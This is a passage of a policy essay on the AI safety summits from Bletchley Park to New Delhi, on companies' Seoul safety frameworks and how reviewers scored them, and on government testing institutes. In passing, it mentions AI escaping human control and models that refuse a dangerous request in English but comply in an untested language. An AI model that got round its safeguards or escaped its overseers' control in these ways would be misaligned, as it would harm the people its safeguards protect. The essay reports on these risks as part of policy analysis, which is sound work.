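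The second protest came from twelve summit participants, who signed the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) on 1 November. Seven signed as organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, and five as individuals. They acknowledged that they were a "limited few" who could not speak for everyone affected.

The participants' demands were more specific than those in the open letter. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first and then add new ones, with independent testing at every stage, legal liability for harm, and regulators who could impose penalties. They rejected voluntary measures as the main remedy and wrote that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". Sunak used almost the same phrase at the end of the summit to justify his new AI Safety Institute, but he relied on the companies'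 consent, while the participants wanted a legal duty.

The AI Now Institute signed both protests and also took part in the summit's second day. The invitation did not stop it from protesting, but it is much harder to tell whether its presence changed any of the wording the governments agreed on.

### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Much of the argument over Bletchley was about which harms to address first. Among the critics, the twelve participants cited a decade of research on discrimination, privacy failures and other harms from existing systems, and argued that it was enough to justify laws at once. By contrast, the catastrophes on the summit's agenda had not yet happened, and Clifford himself told MPs that the risk of serious misuse from current models was relatively low.

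The case for the government's choice is that waiting for equally good evidence about a catastrophe could mean waiting until one has happened. Sunak said people did not need to lose sleep over existential risks yet, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if they occurred. Clifford rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks because he expected much more powerful models within a year.

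A government can in principle work on both kinds of harm. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK National Academies joint statement on the UK's AI Safety Summit* called for this, and the chair's summary described the two as compatible. But a two-day meeting and a parliament both have limited time. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Scientific American in *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that she feared the summit's focus might distract from harms to people's rights.

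Whether her fear was justified depends on whether other bodies were dealing with the harms the summit left out. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported the officials' argument that existing forums covered other parts of AI governance, and judged the summit a substantive contribution. The argument was weaker within the UK. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law, pointed out that the white paper that was supposed to handle bias and misinformation made no regulatory changes.

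The same MPs pressed this point with Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with Clifford. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting an election. Mian did not know, and said the department was still considering the question. Yet the government had just left an AI bill out of its legislative programme, saying it had seen no evidence that regulators lacked powers. This exchange supports the critics better than the guest list does, because the official could not confirm that the work supposedly under way elsewhere had been done.

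The organisers made some room for present harms. One roundtable covered bias and other social harms, and opened with a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious career-type advice to a user who seemed working class. Clifford told MPs that he counted unacceptable bias as a safety risk. He also said that the breadth of "safety", open models and the position of countries that use AI but don't build it were among the hardest questions in the talks. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reported that the organisers kept the press out of the roundtables, so outsiders can't check much of this.

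Some critics wanted a different approach, and adding a few present harms to the list of risks would not meet their objections. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that companies' eagerness to talk about risks had made her suspicious. She preferred to start with people's rights and ask what would protect them. Chinasa Okolo, who attended the summit, noted that a discussion of what frontier models might do leaves out the workers who label their training data.

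The disagreement has continued. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch accepted that long-term risks deserve attention but objected to focusing solely on artificial general intelligence. It also complained that the movements most concerned with long-term risks receive outsized resources because their ideas suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

### Agenda-setting or capture

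Scientific American's report described the companies' role at Bletchley as regulatory capture. Clifford rejected the charge before the MPs, saying that a handful of very large companies had agreed to open their models to testing while small businesses faced no new burden. This is a good answer to the claim that the companies were trying to shut out smaller competitors, but it does not answer the opposite charge, that they helped to keep regulation weak, since they could withdraw from the tests whenever they liked.

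The evidence that the companies helped set the agenda is fairly strong. The government adopted their term, gave them most of the non-government seats at the meeting on testing, and took advice from people with ties to them. It also chose risks that the companies' heads had been warning about since May. But independent scientists had warned about those risks too, and the government had its own reasons to want a subject on which Britain could lead. The companies' influence was probably one cause among several.

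Capture would also require a harmful outcome, and the declaration and the testing agreement are hard to call harmful, since both left the public slightly better protected, or at worst no less protected. The lack of legislation is a more plausible harm. The MPs' committee had recommended a narrowly focused AI bill, and the government's programme of 7 November did not include one. However, Sunak's government had preferred to rely on existing regulators since March, before it took up the summit's subject. To blame the companies, a critic would need evidence that they had pressed ministers to omit the bill, such as a letter or the minutes of a meeting.

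Sunak's later career has added to the suspicion. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (September 2025) covers his request to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the nine companies in the testing agreement. The prospect of such a job can influence ministers while they are in office, but the letter can't show whether it influenced his choice of subject for the 2023 summit.

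## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and what companies did with them

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit and six months after the Bletchley summit, South Korea and Britain announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. At Bletchley, companies had accepted government testing in principle without saying what they would do about a model that failed. In Seoul, they promised to decide in advance how much risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they could not keep below that level.

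The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, nine of them American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. No Chinese company had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley.

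METR, an American non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the three signatories that had detailed policies before Seoul. The two governments were therefore asking the other thirteen signatories to do what these three leading labs had already done.

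The British announcement quotes 22 supporters from outside government. Fourteen spoke for signatories or the Frontier Model Forum, and the other eight came from universities, think tanks and research groups. None came from a trade union, a consumer body or a rights group. The quotations show who endorsed the text, which is weaker evidence than a record of who drafted it.

### What the companies promised

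The core of the text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is a sequence of duties:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitor how close a model is to them.
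3. Describe the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour or protection for unreleased weights.
4. Say what will happen if a model reaches a threshold. The company may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Publish a safety framework that covers these steps by the next summit, in France.

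The companies also promised to report publicly on how they carry out these duties, but they may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or commercial secrets if disclosing them would do disproportionate harm. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. A separate paragraph repeats most of the White House commitments of 2023.

The promise to stop goes well beyond the White House commitments, but how much it constrains a company depends on the threshold, which the company sets. The company also decides which risks count as severe, how to measure them and whether its safeguards are adequate. It "should" take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", and explain how it chose the threshold. The commitments also state that it "should be possible" to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but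 not who should do so.

A company that wants to release a model benefits from a high threshold, or from a test result just below a low one. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) lists this conflict of interest among the difficulties of using thresholds, and notes that a company may also underestimate its risks unintentionally.

Some supporters expected governments to follow up with regulation. Yoshua Bengio said in the British announcement that the voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The British technology department seemed in less of a hurry to regulate. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

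### Four ways to draw the line

Help with biological weapons is one of the most common concerns in the published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the companies' wording, which differs greatly.

| Company | When the model reaches a threshold for biological or related weapons |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | It significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it |
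| OpenAI | It gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | It helps actors with low to medium resources and so adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |
| Meta | It would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios |

Suppose a company finishes a model that can help a novice create a known threat, and a rival's model already on the market can do the same. OpenAI would have to treat the new model as crossing its risk threshold, because it compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Meta might not, because the new model wouldn't uniquely enable the threat. Both companies would be following their published frameworks, and both frameworks satisfy the Seoul commitments.

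Even Anthropic, the company with the longest experience, said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Instead of setting one, it kept a list of worrying capabilities, which it shared only with selected bodies such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. This secrecy is defensible, but it leaves the public unable to check the threshold.

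### Who published a framework

On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, four more companies signed, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025) identified the four as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed eleven published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline, including a draft from xAI. Nvidia later published a twelfth. At the end of 2025, six signatories had still published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

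Eventually, 60% of the signatories published a safety framework, which was the easiest commitment to check. Inflection's failure to do so is the most awkward, because its co-founder Reid Hoffman had said in the British announcement that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published one in mid-2026. None of the companies that missed this commitment faced a penalty. Two prominent Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the commitments.

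### What the reviewers found

Two detailed reviews cover the twelve published frameworks. METR's comparison of December 2025 records which elements each framework contains, without judging their quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table combines METR's findings on the central Seoul duties with SaferAI's scores.

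| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
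| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the twelve frameworks contain all three elements. Cohere's has none of them. The company said it left out self-replicating AI, for example, because it considered the research too immature. Its chief executive had hinted at this approach in May 2024, when he said companies should concentrate on the risks "most likely to create problems".

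The SaferAI scores look worse than they are. They compare a young industry with ones that have managed risk for decades, and a company can keep its Seoul promises and still score badly. A framework that took the best provision from every company would score only 51%. The scores also measure what companies have written, so a company with careful staff and a short document does badly. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME that Google had done some good safety research but made few solid commitments. Scores can also be too generous, because a threshold set far too high can earn full marks for clarity. Stelling and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

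Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate in terms an outsider could verify. Most wrote "severe" or "acceptable" without defining the words. All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The median score was 6% for safeguards against loss of control, one of the two risks on which Britain had focused the Bletchley summit.

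Stelling and colleagues also found that two companies had weakened their frameworks in 2025 without clearly explaining why. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that doubles the pace of AI development, but its new version referred only to "substantially accelerating" it. xAI had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, but now said that it "may" do so. xAI also dropped specific capability thresholds that were in its draft, a month after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on hacking ability. METR still counts xAI's final framework as having thresholds. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach but requires them to give their reasons publicly, so the lack of explanation is a clearer breach than the weaker wording.

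The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses more than the documents. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and company answers gathered up to 3 June. The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The panel found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally.

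### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google did not include a model card, the document in which it usually reports its safety tests. In April, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation of AI* (2025) argued that this broke the promises Google had made at the White House and in Seoul.

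Tulsee Doshi, a Google executive, said on 3 April that the company had already tested the model, had released it only as an "experiment" and would publish a model card at full launch. But Google had offered the model to all its free users days earlier. It published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document, in which it concluded that the model had improved significantly at tasks such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

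On 29 August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians published an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. The letter, *Dear Sir Demis* (PauseAI, 2025), accuses Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and name every government body and outside group that took part in testing.

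Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the British government's testing institute. It told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said it had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

The Seoul text gives Google a stronger defense for its late report than for its silence about government testing. The companies promised to report publicly on their models, but they set no deadline and did not define deployment, so a report five weeks late violates the purpose of the promise more clearly than its wording. They also promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risks, yet for five months Google did not say whether the British institute had tested the model. A defender could answer that a general explanation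 in the company's framework is enough, and nobody has the authority to settle the question.

xAI had a worse record than Google. By the time of the letter, it had published no safety report for Grok 4, which was released in July. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had singled out Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. He concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working". But the letter led Google to name its testers, which it had not done when the press asked earlier.

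### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the frameworks, contained the best-known promise in any of them. Its first version, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each of which paired a level of capability with the safeguards it required. If Anthropic's models reached the next level before its safeguards did, the company would have to pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

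Version 2.2, of May 2025, already contained an exception to the promise. Anthropic said that if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from Anthropic's own models would be small, so the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It no longer commits Anthropic to pause when the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It replaces a fixed trigger with a roadmap of safety work and externally reviewed risk reports. It also contains recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

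Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite to more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, said more bluntly that unilateral commitments make no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". On this reasoning, if one company paused, a less careful company would build the dangerous model first. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

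Members of the Future of Life Institute's panel called such changes a "moving goalpost" and said the changes had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". One member, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The institute advised Anthropic to reverse the change. Anthropic had issued three further versions by 26 May, but the institute's advice was unchanged in July.

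Stelling and colleagues describe a more general problem with exceptions based on competitors. If each company measures its duties against the others, the first to lower its standards lowers them for everyone. Anthropic points to its rivals, and they can point to Anthropic in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum has answered that fixed thresholds would put a careful company at a disadvantage. That is true, but the original promise impressed people because it accepted that disadvantage. Anthropic also already had competition when it first promised to pause, since OpenAI had been selling GPT-4 for six months.

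Anthropic followed the Seoul procedure for changes by publishing its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind. The substance of Anthropic's changes is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the threshold, and the commitments contain no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind.

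The strongest point in Anthropic's favour is that a promise a company would break under pressure protects nobody and might mislead a government into thinking it need not act. But that is an argument for binding law, and it applies equally to whatever voluntary promises replaced the old one.

### From company policy to law

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's rules and for the state laws in California and New York, which make a version of the Seoul promise a legal duty.

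One can read this as lawmakers learning from the companies' experience. In 2023 no legislator knew how to write a rule about abilities that no model yet had. The companies tried out thresholds, tests and reporting lines, outsiders criticised the results, and lawmakers could then choose among working examples. Any provision that one company has adopted is evidence against another company's claim that the provision is unworkable. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said in the British announcement that the Seoul commitments would help lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Moreover, the basic idea came from METR, not from a lab.

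The less flattering reading is that companies wrote the first draft of their own rules and, above all, chose which risks to include. In METR's comparison, the frameworks focus mostly on weapons, hacking and AI that speeds up AI research. Only Cohere's and Nvidia's mention discrimination, and none lists job losses, although the critics of Bletchley wanted both on the agenda.

Such a law can also give companies a reason to write vague commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so a company risks more fines by writing "we will" than by writing "we may". xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework in August 2025, the month before California enacted its law, though no public evidence connects the two.

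The better reading depends on whether a law demands more than the companies had already offered. The European code calls for measurable tiers of risk, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found that companies' practices fall short of the code's standard, so the code is hard to dismiss as a copy of their own policies. California's law gives the suspicion more support, because it requires a company to describe its thresholds but lets the company choose them.

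## The Paris and New Delhi summits: how the hosts changed the subject

The government that hosts an AI summit picks its title and working groups and steers the drafting of its declaration. Britain used this influence at Bletchley Park to put catastrophic risks first, while France in February 2025 and India a year later used it to prioritize investment, adoption and development.

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj et al., 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, counts the references to AI safety in the four summit declarations.

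| Summit | References to AI safety | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

A word count is a crude measure, because a text can deal with a danger under another name. The New Delhi declaration has a section on "secure and trusted AI", for example, though the word "risk" doesn't appear in it either.

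### Paris and Vice President Vance's speech

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris meeting, called the AI Action Summit, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-host. The summit's statement dealt mainly with sustainability, human rights and inclusion. Commerce was much more prominent than at Bletchley. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) cites policymakers who said the shift in priorities from governance to commerce began in Paris.

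Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. The British government said the text lacked clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on AI's effects on national security. Singh and colleagues infer from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit that the United States wanted governments to talk about opportunities and thought Europe's heavy regulation could impede innovation.

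Vance told the audience that he would discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety, the subject the Bletchley summit was named after. According to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*, he said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

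Vance also argued that restricting AI's development now would "unfairly benefit incumbents in the space" (quoted in The Post Millennial's *JD Vance lays out plan for American AI dominance at Paris summit*). This is Stigler's theory applied to AI restrictions in general, and it makes any established company that asks for safety rules look suspect. The argument applies poorly to rules that exempt smaller developers, such as the licences Altman proposed in 2023.

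American business groups liked the speech. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, called it "a much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits focused on safety. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised it for rejecting European-style regulation.

Companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Some met the deadline, but the Seoul text did not assign anyone to collect or compare the frameworks, and Singh and colleagues mention no review of them in Paris. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reported that the emphasis on opportunity disappointed some civil society groups. It called the future of such standards an open question now that the summits had turned to other subjects.

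The Paris summit did produce one new instrument for reporting on safety. The OECD launched a voluntary form, described in its *Shaping trustworthy AI*, on which companies can report how they follow a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries started in 2023. The think tank Brookings studied the reports and found that the flexible format encouraged companies to take part but made their answers hard to compare. It recommended stronger verification.

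### New Delhi: a huge summit with a finished text

India's AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026 and was the first in the series to be held in a developing country. NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a government account, reports about 600,000 attendees and delegations from more than 100 countries. Rai's (2026) *India AI Impact Summit 2026* puts attendance at about 300,000, which is still 2,000 times the attendance at Bletchley. The organisers chose three themes (people, planet and progress) and set up seven working groups, one on "Safe and Trusted AI" and the others on subjects such as skills, inclusion, science and access to AI resources.

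Hardly any of these people could have influenced the declaration, because by the time they arrived governments had little left to settle except who would endorse it. Six days before the summit opened, officials in Brussels sent EU member states a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It differs from the final text only in small corrections and a blank space for the endorsing countries' names.

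The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) makes few demands of those who endorsed it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the governments "take note" of something six times, including a charter on access to AI and a collection of successful AI projects that other countries could copy. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document means acknowledging that it exists without endorsing it. On security, the governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation".

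Singh and colleagues report that the working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of resources for testing AI systems in developing countries. The declaration instead mentions a "Trusted AI Commons" with much the same purpose. If this is the same project, someone removed "safety" from its name before the draft of 10 February, but the public record doesn't show who or why.

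The declaration required little of countries, and a wide range of them endorsed it. The embassy's copy lists 87 countries, the EU and the UN agricultural fund, and others joined later. China, Russia and every member of the G7 endorsed it. The United States did so one day after the White House official Michael Kratsios had told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Its endorsement was consistent with that statement because the declaration doesn't govern anything.

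Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration is harder to explain. Britain had rejected the Paris statement as too vague on global governance and too weak on national security, but the later one omits national security and is no clearer about global governance. Perhaps Britain's priorities had changed by 2026, or perhaps it had other reasons in 2025 that it did not state.

### What the companies promised in New Delhi

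On 19 February India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments and called company leaders to join Modi on stage. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

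The companies promised to publish statistics on how people use their AI systems, to help governments make policy on jobs and skills. They also promised to work on testing how well AI performs in different languages and cultural settings, especially those that developers have neglected. The table compares these commitments, as detailed in ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), with the Seoul commitments.

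| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from the most capable models | Data on AI use, and tests across languages and cultures |
| Firmest promise | Not to develop or deploy a model whose risk the company can't keep below its own threshold | To publish usage statistics, and to test models in some languages |
| Weakest wording | Take advice from home governments "as appropriate" | "Aspire to improve" performance for users across the globe |
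| Deadline | Safety framework by the Paris summit | Statistics by the next summit, no date for the language tests |
| Who checks | Nobody named | Nobody named, though The Asia Group expects companies to report through channels such as the Hiroshima form |

The promise on usage data is as firm as the Seoul promise to publish a framework, and it has the same kind of deadline. Outsiders will easily see whether a company has published something, but the statistics will be harder to judge, since only the company has the raw data and it decides how to group them. According to the text in AGORA, the Seoul signatories also said they should give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details too sensitive to publish. ThePrint's account of the New Delhi commitments contains nothing similar.

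The promise on languages is looser. Companies will test in "a subset of languages" and can choose the tools, benchmarks and AI systems. A company that tested one model in Hindi and Swahili, with a benchmark it had developed with a local university, could reasonably claim to have kept the promise without publishing the score or fixing any problems it found.

The biggest difference from Seoul is that nothing in the New Delhi commitments could stop a company from releasing a model. The older promises remained in force, but *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) pointed out that the new ones did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk. Altman's and Hassabis's companies had just promised usage statistics and language tests, yet in their speeches at the summit Altman said that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years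 away, and Hassabis said that artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years.

Even people who worry about catastrophic risks disagreed about the commitments. Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all", and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of these topics were included in the official outcome.

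### The investments

The business announcements were far more specific than the safety outcomes. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion for AI infrastructure, and the Adani Group pledged $100 billion for data centres that run on renewable energy. Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. His forecast is hard to compare with the two pledges, because Reliance plans to spend its money over seven years and Adani has until 2035. Some of the other announcements were not new. According to The Asia Group, Microsoft's $50 billion for developing countries by 2030 was an existing commitment.

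Signatories of the New Delhi commitments made deals the same week. OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of a new data centre business at Tata Consultancy Services, and Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru and announced a partnership with Infosys, another Indian technology company. Perrigo concluded that the summit, like the one in Paris, was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for its host as a diplomatic meeting.

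The investments could also worsen India's water shortages. Singh and colleagues' collection estimates that Indian data centres will use 358 billion litres of water a year by 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025. Most of the centres are in cities already short of water, and India lets companies build them without a comprehensive environmental assessment. The declaration responds with voluntary principles on efficient AI.

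### Whose risks belong on the agenda

Supporters of the new agenda argue that Bletchley left out what most of the world worries about. For a farmer who needs crop advice or a hospital with no radiologist, an AI system that doesn't work in the local language is a more immediate problem than one that escapes human control. Rai praises the New Delhi summit for adding development and inclusion to a debate about frontier risks. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that no credible Western summit would have used India's slogan, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", but she liked that it made happiness and welfare respectable subjects.

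Language tests can also be safety tests, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in a language its developer never checked. Tech Policy Press' *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all* explains that developers often rely on translated tests or tests made for a different setting, and that their training data poorly represent most of the world's 7,000 or more languages. It adds that, besides testing, companies need better data and more knowledge of local cultures.

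Dependence is another risk that looks larger from outside the United States and China, which together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, said in New Delhi that every government and hospital that uses AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". He had a commercial reason to say this, because his company sells an alternative to American models. But Yoshua Bengio, who has no such product, also warned against a world in which two dominant countries each control part of the globe.

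The less favourable view is that the change suited companies and governments that wanted fewer constraints. American business groups' praise for Vance supports this view, as does an agreement that India and the United States announced around the time of the New Delhi summit. According to The Asia Group, both governments pledged regulation that puts growth ahead of restriction.

The declaration also neglects many of the present harms that critics of Bletchley wanted on the agenda. It does not mention discrimination, privacy or human rights. It covers retraining for workers but not job losses, although India's large technology workforce may be especially exposed to AI coding tools. Mishi Choudhary, an Indian technology lawyer and civil liberties activist, told Perrigo she was "still waiting for discussions on job eliminations, power infrastructure, and impact on artists". The governments also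 did not confront the concentration of computing power, which is central to the case for a development agenda.

The needs of developing countries explain why language and access were added to the agenda, but not why safety had to be dropped. India's own working group had proposed a collection of safety tests for developing countries, which showed that the agenda could include both. A better explanation is that India wanted a broad consensus, and the United States, China and Russia could all endorse a text without constraints.

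None of this is evidence that companies captured the two summits. Vance and Kratsios stated their governments' positions openly, and France and India had their own reasons to promote investment. No public document shows a company asking either host to drop safety. Companies may have had influence without asking, since a government hoping to attract billions of dollars has little reason to embarrass investors. But that would be true of almost any government that wants an AI industry, so a claim of capture needs a more specific mechanism.

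### Access for civil society, and the next summit

The New Delhi summit was much easier to enter than Bletchley, but attendees told NBC News (*India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, 2026) that fewer of the top government and business leaders who make policy were there than before. Long queues kept some delegates from their own panels. On the day the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke, the organisers restricted entry at short notice, and the hall was more than half empty.

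Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Nolan that anyone who saw only the photo opportunities would "think the summit was exclusively about Silicon Valley's Impact in India". Away from the cameras, he found countries, companies and communities eager to build AI that is open-source, under national control and suited to local cultures.

Civil society groups also organised their own meetings. On 17 February, a week after the declaration was revised, the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi held one of the summit's largest official satellite events. According to the Global Network Initiative's *On the eve of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the event brought together regulators, diplomats, companies and campaigners, with an emphasis on speakers from developing countries.

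Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. In April 2026, Singh and colleagues still treated its agenda as open and suggested that the Swiss start talks on an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit AI models for countries and start-ups that can't afford to. Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026) announced regular calls, starting in spring 2026, to prepare for the meeting. These give civil society groups a chance to comment before the text is finished. The usage statistics that companies promised in New Delhi are due by the Geneva summit.

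## Government testing institutes that depend on company access

At Bletchley Park in 2023, nine companies agreed in principle to let governments test their next models, and Britain and the United States announced institutes to do the work. Both were first called the AI Safety Institute. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither can force a company to hand over a model, so both need developers' permission to test unreleased ones. An institute that annoys a developer may lose access to its next model.

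The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026).

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Head in autumn 2026 | Henry de Zoete | An acting director |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
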